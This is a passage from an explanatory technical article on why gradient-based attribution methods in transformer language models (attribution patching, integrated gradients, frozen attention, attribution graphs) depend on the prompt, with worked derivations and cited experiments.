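# Context dependence of gradient-based attribution in transformers

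## Transformers, derivatives and attribution

Gradient-based attribution methods estimate how much one part of a neural network, or of its input, affects another part. They use derivatives, which take little compute, so researchers who study the inside of large language models use these methods to search many thousands of components for the few that matter to some behaviour. But a derivative describes a function near one point, and for a language model that point is a particular prompt. The same component can score high on one prompt and near zero on the next, so it is unclear how much a score describes the component rather than just the prompt.

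### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is small, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Like nearly all large language models, it is a transformer.

A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at each token's position in the sequence. In the largest GPT-2, this vector has 1,600 entries. It begins as the token's embedding, a learned vector that encodes little more than the token's identity. Each of the model's 48 layers then computes something from the current vectors and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the residual stream to a communication channel.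 The stream does no processing of its own, and at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added.

A layer consists of an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. Attention is the only place where information moves between positions. The block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. If $x_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$, the output of one head at position $t$ is

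$$\text{head}_t = \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, W_O W_V\, x_j, \qquad A_{t,j} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x_t)\cdot(W_K x_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right).$$

The $W$s are learned matrices and $d_{\text{head}}$ is the size of the head's internal vectors. Position $t$ supplies a query, $W_Q x_t$, and every position up to and including $t$ supplies a key, $W_K x_j$. The softmax turns the match between query and keys into positive weights $A_{t,j}$ that add up to one. These weights are the attention pattern, and they determine how much the head reads from each position. The head copies a value, $W_V x_j$, from each position, and $W_O$ converts the result back to the dimensions of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of positions is separable from what the head moves, but both formulas take the same residual vectors as input.

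The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two matrices are the neurons, and a block typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries.

The model normalizes the input to each block. LayerNorm, the older scheme, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Llama 2 and other newer models don't subtract the mean, and divide by the root mean square instead. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that LayerNorm would be linear, apart from an added constant, if the divisor were fixed. But the divisor depends on the vector, so LayerNorm is nonlinear.

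After the last layer, the model normalizes the residual vector once more and multiplies it by the output matrix, $W_U$, which has one row per vocabulary token. Each token's score, called its logit, is the dot product of the normalized vector with that token's row, plus a constant in some models. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Attention heads use information only from their own and earlier positions, so a change at one position can affect only that position and later ones. The source position is where a representation changes, and the target position is where the effect is measured.

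### Jacobians and the backward pass

The derivative of a function is the rate at which its output changes per unit of change in its input, for very small changes. For $f(x) = x^2$ it is 2 at $x = 1$ and 6 at $x = 3$. A function that takes a vector and returns one number has a derivative for each entry of the vector, and the list of them is the gradient. When the output is a vector too, the derivatives fill a matrix, the Jacobian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $k$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes with input $k$. The Jacobian that matters most for transformers is

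$$J = \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}},$$

where $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual vector at layer $\ell$ and source position $t$, and $h_{L,t'}$ is the final-layer vector at target position $t'$. If someone adds a small vector $\delta$ at the source, the target moves by approximately $J\delta$. In the largest GPT-2 this matrix has 2.56 million entries, and that is for a single prompt, a single layer and a single pair of positions.

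Most uses don't require the full Jacobian $J$. It is enough to pick a direction $v$ in the output space and compute how the output changes along it. This is the vector-Jacobian product $v^{\top}J$, which has one number per entry of the source vector. A backward pass computes it. The software first runs the model forward and stores the intermediate values, then starts from $v$ at the output and works back through the layers, multiplying by each layer's derivatives. By the chain rule, when the calculation reaches layer $\ell$, it holds the derivative of the chosen output with respect to every entry of the residual stream at every position in that layer. A single backward pass therefore covers all source positions.

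This is the same backpropagation that trains neural networks. According to the survey *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), a single backward pass yields the whole gradient of a function with $n$ inputs and one output, while the forward method needs $n$ passes. Computing that gradient often takes four or five times as much computation as evaluating the function, according to the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). The advantage shrinks as the number of outputs grows, since each backward pass gives only one row of the Jacobian. Computing the full matrix for the largest GPT-2 takes 1,600 passes.

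*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) uses the single pass to attribute a prediction to input tokens. It sets $v$ to the target token's row of the output matrix, so that the chosen output is that token's logit, and scores each input token by the length of $v^{\top}J$ at its position. This length is, to first order, the largest shift in the logit that a unit-size change to the input token's embedding could produce. In a small Llama 3.2 model, the method traced a prediction that someone was a "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and a prediction of "conservative" to "the South".

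### Attribution and intervention

A gradient gives the rate at which the output would change with a variable, but not how large that variable is. Attribution methods therefore multiply the gradient by a quantity of interest. If $M$ is a number that summarises the model's output, such as one token's logit, and $a$ is an internal activation, then $\nabla_a M \cdot a$ estimates how much $M$ would fall if $a$ were set to zero. Similarly, $\nabla_a M \cdot (a' - a)$ estimates how much $M$ would change if $a$ were replaced by $a'$, the corresponding activation on a second prompt.

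An intervention measures the effect of an activation instead of estimating it. The experimenter changes the activation, runs the rest of the model, and compares the outputs. The most common version is activation patching, where the new value comes from a run on another prompt. Neel Nanda explains it in *Attribution Patching* (2023) with the prompt "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the smallest GPT-2 correctly completes with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" corrupts the prompt and flips the answer to "John". The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt, replaces one residual vector with its counterpart from the original run, and records how far the difference between the two names' logits moves back towards "Mary". Repeating this for every layer and position shows which vectors matter. In the early layers, only the vector at the changed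 name does. Around layers 7 and 8, the information moves to the last token, where the model makes its prediction.

The trouble is the number of runs. Each patch needs a forward pass of its own, and as Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note, a state-of-the-art model may have billions of places to patch. Attribution patching replaces the runs with a first-order estimate. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, with $\delta = a' - a$, the true effect and its estimate are

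$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

Attribution patching uses two forward passes to get the activations on both prompts and one backward pass to get the gradient for every activation in the model. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. For the largest GPT-2 on a prompt of 100 tokens, Nanda calculates that patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much compute as four, a speedup of 30,000 times. Nanda concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible experimenter would patch coarsely first and go into detail only where that found something. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) applies the same formula to the connections between components and averages the scores over a set of prompt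 pairs.

The estimate ignores curvature. If $M(a) = a^2$, $a = 1$ and $\delta = 1$, the true effect is 3 but the estimate is 2. In a transformer, the size of the error depends heavily on what one patches. Nanda found the approximation decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as a whole residual vector. Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was about 20% on the task with the two names and 53% on factual completion. The two tasks also used different corruptions, a swapped name in one and a random token in the other, so the prompts alone may not explain the difference. One head in GPT-2 that detects repeated tokens ranked seventh by activation patching but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which understated its effect more than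 fourfold. Zhang and Wang trace most of the error to how the network responds downstream of the patch, and found that the curvature of the patched neuron itself predicts almost none of it.

These errors are systematic. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) gives an illustration on GPT-2 in which four components account for 80% of the total error, and the estimates for many components on one prompt are off in the same direction. A few real interventions can therefore correct many unchecked estimates. Nanda suggests a simpler approach, using attribution patching to draw up a shortlist and then checking the shortlist with real patching.

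But checking an estimate against an intervention tests only whether the linear approximation holds, not whether the result generalises. Activation patching on the sentence about the bag gives the exact effect of an activation on that sentence, but it does not measure anything the two prompts share. Nanda notes that the experiment doesn't show how GPT-2 recognises that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both versions.

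### The logit lens

The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist described in *interpreting GPT* (2020), is a much cruder way to learn what an activation does, and it uses no derivatives. It applies the final normalization and the output matrix directly to the residual vector from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This turns any residual vector into a ranking of vocabulary tokens, and it treats each token's row of the output matrix as that token's direction at every layer.

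On the largest GPT-2, the rankings often make sense well before the final layer. After "GPT-3, an aut", the middle layers rank "oreceptor" highest, and later layers rank the correct "oregressive" highest. In other cases, the lens shows the answer only in the very last layers, as when a prompt repeats a phrase about the word "plasma" and the model correctly predicts the repeated word.

The logit lens was not guaranteed to work. A model could rotate its vectors at every layer without losing information, and the lens would then produce gibberish. nostalgebraist suggests that the additive layers discourage this, because a layer that adds little to a vector leaves it in the same coordinates. Both this argument and the lens are weakest far from the output. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose et al., 2023) shows an example in which the lens gave no interpretable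 predictions on GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21.

The logit lens assumes that the Jacobian from the middle layer to the last layer is the identity matrix. Because it uses the same matrix for every prompt, it cannot show how context changes a direction's effect. A Jacobian computed on one prompt reflects that prompt's context but may not hold for any other.

In an experiment at Anthropic, Gurnee and colleagues (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026) gave a Claude model a Spanish passage with a question about it, and replaced the internal direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model processed the question. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered "French" instead of "Spanish". When asked to name a famous author in that language, it answered Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. When asked simply to continue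 the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The direction for "Spanish" can therefore raise the token "Spanish" on one prompt and a novelist's name on another, and a gradient taken on either prompt would measure only the effect on that prompt. This leaves open which effects belong to the representation and which to the prompt.

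## Why the Jacobian changes with the input

A linear function $f(x) = Wx$ has the same Jacobian, $W$, at every $x$. If a transformer were entirely linear, a gradient computed on one prompt would hold on every other. Much of a transformer is linear: the value and output matrices of the attention heads, the matrices of each MLP, the final output matrix, and the addition of each block's output to the residual stream. The Jacobian changes with the input because of the remaining operations, which are the softmax in attention, the activation function in the MLP, and the division in the normalization.

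Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* gives good evidence that the Jacobian changes with the input only through the attention weights, the nonlinear factor in each activation function and the divisor in each normalization. Golden fixed these quantities at their values for a given prompt and then computed the Jacobian. In Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, multiplying the resulting matrices by the token embeddings reproduced the model's final vector with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied the same way, did not come close to reproducing it. Golden's matrices are exact only for the prompt they were computed on, because every new prompt changes all the fixed quantities, so Golden had to compute new matrices each time.

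### Activation functions and normalization

Without its constant terms, a basic MLP block computes $W_{\text{down}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{up}}x)$, where $\sigma$ is the activation function. Its Jacobian is

$$W_{\text{down}}\;\text{diag}\big(\sigma'(W_{\text{up}}x)\big)\;W_{\text{up}}.$$

The outer matrices are the same for every input. The diagonal matrix between them has one entry per neuron, the slope of $\sigma$ at that neuron's current input. For ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the slope is 0 or 1, so a neuron either passes on a small change in full or blocks it. Smoother functions behave similarly. For example, SiLU, which multiplies $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$, has a slope of 1.05 at $z = 4$ and $-0.05$ at $z = -4$.

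Many newer models use a gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two numbers, $\text{SiLU}(g)\cdot u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}}\cdot x$. By the product rule, its gradient is

$$\text{SiLU}(g)\,w_{\text{up}} + u\,\text{SiLU}'(g)\,w_{\text{gate}}.$$

In these blocks, even the sign of the derivative with respect to $g$ can depend on the context. Where the slope of SiLU is positive, raising $g$ raises the neuron's output if $u$ is positive and lowers it if $u$ is negative. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) computed the Jacobian of these blocks token by token in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. At every layer, the blocks could amplify a small change in the most sensitive direction, and the amplification increased towards the final layers, where the neurons were most active.

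For the normalization in newer models, which divides by the root mean square $r$ of the vector's entries, the Jacobian is

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(I - \frac{xx^{\top}}{\lVert x\rVert^2}\right),$$

apart from the learned scale. The factor $1/r$ means that a small vector has half the effect on the next block if the residual vector it joins is twice as long. The part in brackets removes whatever portion of the change is parallel to $x$, because lengthening a vector makes no difference once the model has normalized it. So a direction's effect depends partly on its overlap with everything else in the stream. This second effect is probably the minor one. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, studied how many independent directions survive in the Jacobian of untrained feedforward networks, and found that the projection costs very few of them compared with the effect of each block's scale relative to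 the stream.

### The derivative of an attention head

MLPs and normalization work on one position at a time, so other tokens affect their derivatives only through their earlier effect on the residual vector at that position. An attention head's derivative also depends directly on the vectors at other positions.

Take a head at position $t$. Let $z_j$ be its score for position $j$, the number that goes into the softmax, and let $a_j$ be the resulting attention weight. To keep the formulas short, let the value $v_j = W_O W_V x_j$ include the output matrix. The head's output is then $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. For a source position $s$ earlier than $t$, the product rule gives

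$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_s} = a_s W_O W_V + \sum_j v_j\,\frac{\partial a_j}{\partial z_s}\,(\nabla_{x_s} z_s)^{\top}.$$

The first term has no sum because $x_s$ affects no value except its own. In the second term, $x_s$ affects only its own score, but the weights must add up to one, so changing that score shifts all of them. The derivative of the softmax is $a_s(1-a_s)$ for the position's own weight and $-a_j a_s$ for each other weight. Substituting these into the sum gives

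$$a_s v_s - a_s\sum_j a_j v_j = a_s(v_s - o),$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial x_s} = \underbrace{a_s\,W_O W_V}_{\text{value path}} + \underbrace{a_s\,(v_s - o)\,(\nabla_{x_s} z_s)^{\top}}_{\text{pattern path}}, \qquad \nabla_{x_s} z_s = \frac{W_K^{\top}W_Q\,x_t}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

The value path is a fixed matrix times one number that depends on the prompt, so context can only scale it. Much less of the pattern path is fixed. It responds to changes in $x_s$ along a single direction, which depends on the query at position $t$, and it moves the output along $v_s - o$, which depends on the values at every position the head attends to. If the source's value equals the head's output, shifting attention towards the source leaves the output unchanged.

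When the source is also the querying position, so that $s = t$, changing $x_t$ changes the query and with it the score of every position. This adds a further term,

$$\sum_j a_j\,(v_j - o)\,\frac{(W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}.$$

*A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (Do and Thai, 2026) derives all three terms and shows that the query term depends on how much the attended vectors differ, and is zero if they are identical. At the fifth position of a prompt, where the head attends to five vectors, this term can change the output in at most four independent directions, however large the model is.

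Researchers disagree about whether the pattern path is large enough to matter. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) omits it when tracing a token's influence on later positions, because the path's size shrinks with the square root of the head's dimension when attention is saturated, meaning that nearly all the weight is on one position. Jaca and colleagues looked for such saturation in the DeepSeek model and didn't find it. The entropy of the attention patterns, which measures how widely attention is spread, fluctuated between 0.4 and 0.8 of its maximum.

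Do and Thai compared the effects of small changes when the attention weights were fixed and when they were allowed to vary. At one point in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium, they found a 47-dimensional subspace in which every change shrank with fixed weights but grew with varying weights. They found similar reversals in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, though they tested only two prompts per model. Most of the reversals came from the query term, which is absent when the source is an earlier position. The shortcut in *AlphaToken* may therefore be safer between positions than within one.

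### A head with two positions

Suppose a head reads only two positions, whose values are the numbers 1 and 0. Its output is the weight on the first position, $o = a_1$. On one prompt the scores are (2, 0), so the weight is $e^2/(e^2+1) = 0.881$. On another prompt the first position holds the same vector, but the head has a different query, so the scores are (−2, 0) and the weight is 0.119.

| Scores | Value-path derivative, $a_1$ | Pattern-path factor, $a_1(v_1 - o)$ |
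|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| (2, 0) | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| (0, 0) | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| (−2, 0) | 0.119 | 0.105 |

The value-path derivative differs about sevenfold between the two prompts, even though the source representation is identical. The pattern-path factor is 0.105 on both, because $0.881 \times 0.119 = 0.119 \times 0.881$.

But the pattern path as a whole differs between the two prompts, because the factor multiplies the gradient of the score, which depends on the query. The simplest way to turn scores of (2, 0) into (−2, 0) is to reverse the sign of the query, which also reverses the gradient. Suppose a small change to the source raises its value by 0.1 and, on the first prompt, also raises its score by 0.1. To first order, the output rises by 0.0881 through the value path and 0.0105 through the pattern path, or 0.0986 in total. On the second prompt, the same change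 lowers the score, so the output rises by only 0.0119 − 0.0105 = 0.0014, about seventy times less.

### Saturation and large changes

With scores of (8, 0), nearly all the attention is on the first position and the pattern-path factor is only 0.0003. The derivative therefore predicts that lowering the first score by 8 would change the output by about −0.003. But scores of (0, 0) split the attention evenly, so the real change is about −0.5, almost 190 times the estimate.

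In the opposite direction, the estimate is too large. At (0, 0) the factor is 0.25, so the derivative predicts that raising the score by 8 would raise the output by 2, but the weight can't exceed 1, and the actual rise is about 0.5.

Both derivatives are correct, but a change of 8 is large for a softmax. At (8, 0), lowering the score by 0.1 has an effect 5% larger than the derivative predicts, while lowering it by 1 has an effect 72% larger. *Transformer Field Theory* (2026) uses this kind of relative error to measure how far a transformer's response departs from linearity, and reports that the response is close to linear only within a limited range of perturbation sizes. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that this range shrinks where the function curves sharply. The linear approximation can be excellent for tiny changes. When Jaca and colleagues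 slightly perturbed a token's embedding, the effect in the middle layers grew almost exactly in proportion to the perturbation, with a fitted exponent of 0.993.

Attribution patching usually takes larger steps because it replaces an activation with one from another prompt. In the open model Pythia-12B, *AtP* found many keys and queries whose replacement had a large real effect but a small estimated one. In many of these cases, the replacement changed the attention weights a lot, and recomputing the softmax exactly corrected most of them.

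Saturation also affects positions that a head ignores. At (−8, 0) the first position has a weight of 0.0003, and the pattern-path factor is as small as it was at (8, 0). *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule of thumb that a small weight $a$ becomes large only once the score has changed by about $\log(1/a)$, which here is 8. A near-zero gradient is therefore weak evidence that the head could never attend to that position. It shows only that a slight change would not make the head do so.

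### Integrated gradients

One remedy is to take the derivative somewhere else. Halfway between the two sets of scores, at (4, 0), it predicts a change of −0.14, which is much closer to −0.5 than −0.003 was. Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the derivative along the whole straight line between two inputs. For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the attribution to entry $i$ is

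$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The baseline is supposed to represent the absence of information. It might be a black image for an image classifier, or all-zero embeddings for a language model. Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradients at 20 to 300 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a plain gradient attributes nothing to $x$, although moving from 0 to 2 changed the output by 1. The average slope over that interval is 1/2, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the correct value of 1. Attributions computed this way always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. For the saturated head, the average pattern-path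 factor between scores of 8 and 0 is 0.0625, and multiplying it by 8 gives 0.5.

How much this helps on a real model depends on the task. *EAP-GP* (2025) used different kinds of gradient to choose which connections in a model to keep, then measured how well the remaining circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. On a task about countries and their capitals, with 99.2% of the connections removed, circuits chosen with plain gradients scored 44%, those chosen with integrated gradients scored 75%, and those chosen with a path that adapts to avoid flat regions scored 83%. On the task with two names, at about the same size, the scores were 56%, 60% and 61%, and for some larger circuits plain gradients did slightly better than integrated ones.

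The average's weak point is that it depends on the choice of baseline. If the line for the saturated head runs from (8, 0) to (4, 0) instead of (0, 0), the average factor falls from 0.0625 to 0.0044. Both averages are exact for the change they describe, so the choice between them has to be made on grounds other than mathematics. With several inputs, the two endpoints fix the total but not how to divide it among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the division depends on the path as well as the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The straight line gives all the credit to $x_1$, while a method that changes one input at a time and averages over both orders gives each input half. They concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective".

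The choice of baseline makes a measurable difference on image models. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested ordinary integrated gradients on 500 images with three baselines. It scored 0.16 with an image of zeros, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the image (higher is better). *FRInGe* (2026) describes earlier attempts to reduce this dependence by averaging over many baselines, but someone still has to choose which baselines to include.

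Language models pose an additional difficulty because ordinary text never contains an embedding of zero. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu and colleagues integrated gradients from a baseline of zero embeddings on the prompt where a plain gradient had traced "liberal" to "Columbia". The result gave far too much credit to the first few tokens and obscured "Columbia". Near the baseline, the model was processing vectors unlike anything in its training data, and the gradients were large and fell almost entirely on the earliest positions because attention heads tend to put spare weight on the start of a sequence. These gradients dominated the average. Integration also took about 20 times as much computation as the plain gradient.

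A model trained to fill in masked words avoids part of this problem. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses the mask token's embedding as the baseline for such a model, because training has made that embedding mean "no information at this position". Models trained only to predict the next token have no equivalent embedding.

Integrated gradients returns zero when the whole path lies in a flat region. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) counts this as a failure, but in its ReLU example the output is zero at both ends of the path, so there is no difference to attribute.

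More seriously, integration corrects the error from large steps but doesn't remove the dependence on context. In the two-position head, the output is linear in the source's value as long as the scores stay fixed. Every derivative along the line is then equal, so the average is still 0.881 on one prompt and 0.119 on the other.

### Many layers

A full model stacks dozens of these blocks. If $J_\ell$ is the Jacobian of what block $\ell$ computes across all positions, the residual connection adds the identity matrix $I$ to it, and the chain rule multiplies the blocks together:

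$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = (I + J_L)(I + J_{L-1})\cdots(I + J_1).$$

With two blocks, the Jacobian is $I + J_1 + J_2 + J_2J_1$. Each term corresponds to a path that goes through or skips each block. $J_2$ depends on the vectors that block 1 produces, so a different prompt changes both $J_1$ and $J_2$, and therefore their product.

The identity term limits this compounding because it is the same on every prompt. In Everett's untrained feedforward networks, short paths, which skip most blocks, account for most of the Jacobian's size. But the identity connects a position only to itself, so in the per-layer formula in *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), it disappears whenever the source and target positions differ. Every path between two different positions passes through at least one attention head, and the path's strength depends on where that head attends. If a path runs through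 the value paths of three heads in a row, each with a weight of 0.881, the weights multiply to 0.68. If each weight is 0.119, they multiply to 0.0017, so a sevenfold difference at each head becomes a 400-fold difference across the path.

The Jacobian also depends on prompt length. Jaca and colleagues found that the largest stretching factor of an attention block, taken over the whole sequence, grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

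Depth can also make the gradient vary erratically between nearby inputs, a problem called gradient shattering. For this reason, *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) uses a modified gradient instead of the raw one to find neurons to intervene on.

Finally, paths with opposite signs can nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the derivative overstates the second effect by 5%, the estimated total is 0.0025, one-twentieth of the true value. *AtP* describes this failure and gives three severe cases among MLP neurons. In two of them, the direct effect was about 5 and 12 times the total effect, which is consistent with cancellation, but the third neuron had no direct effect.

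## Holding attention fixed and explaining it separately

An attention head's derivative has a value path, which is a fixed matrix times one attention weight, and a pattern path, which depends on the query and on every value the head reads. Many researchers omit the pattern path by recording each head's attention pattern on the prompt, treating it as a constant, and differentiating the rest of the model. This technique, called frozen attention, shows what the heads copied and where they copied it to. Why each head attended where it did has to be explained separately. Elhage and colleagues worked out this division in 2021 for small models with attention but no MLPs.

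### Sums over paths

Once the pattern is constant, a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors it reads, so the head is linear. Take two such heads in successive layers, ignoring MLPs and normalization. Let $W^{(1)}$ and $W^{(2)}$ be the heads' combined value and output matrices, and $A^{(1)}$ and $A^{(2)}$ their recorded patterns. The effect of source position $s$ on a later position $t$ is then

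$$\frac{\partial x^{\text{out}}_t}{\partial x_s} = A^{(1)}_{t,s}W^{(1)} + A^{(2)}_{t,s}W^{(2)} + \sum_{m=s}^{t} A^{(2)}_{t,m}A^{(1)}_{m,s}\,W^{(2)}W^{(1)}.$$

The first two terms are the paths through a single head. In the sum, the first head copies something from $s$ to position $m$, and the second head copies it from $m$ to $t$. The matrices all come from the model's weights, so they are the same on every prompt. The prompt affects only the attention weights, which are scalars that multiply the matrices.

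Because the frozen model is linear, the contributions of the paths add up exactly to the total, and a researcher can rank them by size. A deep model has too many paths to list, since their number grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Freezing the attention weights changes only the backward pass. The model runs forward as usual, and the software then treats them as constants when it differentiates. The drawback is that an effect that works entirely by redirecting a head's attention gets a derivative of zero.

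### The detached Jacobian

Golden's reconstruction of a model's final vector extends freezing to the whole model. It works because every nonlinear step has the form $A(x)\cdot x$, and Golden holds each factor $A(x)$ at its value on the prompt. Golden calls the Jacobian of what remains the detached Jacobian, $J^+$. If $x_0, \dots, x_k$ are the token embeddings, the model's final vector is

$$y = \sum_{i=0}^{k} J^+_i\, x_i,$$

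with one matrix per token. The equation holds by construction in any model whose layers have no additive constants, so the error of less than $10^{-13}$ confirms only that Golden computed the matrices correctly. It is not evidence for any particular account of how the model works.

Other choices of what to freeze would fit equally well. Suppose a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3. Treating the 2 as constant attributes the whole output of 6 to the 3, while treating the 3 as constant attributes it to the 2. Golden freezes the gate, which attributes the whole output to the other factor.

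An exact decomposition of the output also doesn't predict how the output responds to a change. Suppose the source vector in the two-position head grows by 1% while the query stays the same. The source's value rises from 1 to 1.01, and its score goes from 2 to 2.02 on the first prompt and from −2 to −2.02 on the second.

| | Scores (2, 0) | Scores (−2, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Head's output | 0.881 | 0.119 |
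| Frozen derivative × source vector | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| Ordinary derivative × source vector | 1.091 | −0.091 |
| Real change when the source grows by 1% | +0.0109 | −0.0009 |
| Change predicted by the frozen derivative | +0.0088 | +0.0012 |
| Change predicted by the ordinary derivative | +0.0109 | −0.0009 |

On both prompts, the frozen derivative reproduces the head's output and the ordinary derivative does not. However, only the ordinary derivative gives the correct change in output. The frozen derivative's estimate of the change is 19% too low on the first prompt and has the wrong sign on the second, where a longer source vector reduces the head's attention to it.

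Golden says the detached Jacobian is accurate only at the exact input and would be "extremely different" a short distance away. Golden argues that this matters less for language models because a prompt can contain only the embeddings of real tokens. That is a fair defence if the aim is to describe one prediction, but it doesn't apply to interventions on middle-layer activations, which can take any value.

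The matrices contain readable information about the prompt. When Llama 3.2 3B continues "The bridge out of Marin is the", the strongest output directions of its matrices correspond to plausible next words such as "most" and "first", and the strongest input directions correspond to words in the prompt such as "bridge" and "Marin". Golden also computed matrices on the phrase "The Golden Gate", applied them to the embeddings of other prompts, and mixed the result into a middle layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". The matrices can therefore transfer a concept to another prompt, though this was a pilot with one example for each of three models.

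### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) use frozen attention to map the computation behind a single prediction. They mainly study an 18-layer model and Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first train an auxiliary network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs using millions of units, only about a hundred of which are active at each token position. Many of these units, or learned features, correspond to something recognisable, such as the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

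For a given prompt, the researchers substitute the transcoder for the MLPs, freeze the attention patterns and the normalization divisors, and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output was wrong. The resulting model matches the original's output exactly, but only on that prompt. Its active features become the nodes of an attribution graph. Leaving aside that a feature can write to several layers, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

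$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\; e_t^{\top}\, J^{\text{frozen}}\, d_s,$$

where $a_s$ is how active the source feature is, $d_s$ is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and $e_t$ is the direction the target feature reads. $J^{\text{frozen}}$ is the Jacobian between their layers and positions with attention patterns, normalization divisors and MLP outputs all held constant. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so each edge is a definite share of that input. The full graph can have millions of edges, and the researchers prune it. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour.

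One of their prompts gives the name of a fictional organisation, "The National Digital Analytics Group", and the first letter of its acronym. The model correctly adds "DAG". The graph's three main paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", and each runs through features for writing that word's first letter. Attention only has to carry the words forward here, so an account that holds attention fixed is informative. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, but the researchers suspect it acts mainly by changing attention patterns, an effect the graph leaves out.

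On other prompts, this omission leaves the graph with little explanatory value. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, so it explains only that the model wrote "Sally" because the word was in the prompt, not why the heads attended to that word over the others. Similarly, when the model picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer to the letter B but omits the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues write that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

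They also changed features and compared the results with predictions from the graphs, which were reasonably good a few layers after the change and much worse many layers later. The frozen patterns may be one reason, but the transcoder may also use different mechanisms from the MLPs it replaces, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of freezing.

Researchers still freeze attention this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) builds its graphs with the open-source tool circuit-tracer and notes the same trade-off, that the direct effects are exact but exclude the features' influence on attention patterns.

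### Attributing attention scores to pairs of features

The missing half needs a different kind of attribution because an attention score depends on two vectors at once. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start from the fact that the score, before the softmax, is linear in each of the two vectors separately. They train sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a residual vector as a sum of learned features. If the querying position has features with activations $f_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the position it looks at has activations $g_k$ and directions $w_k$, the score is

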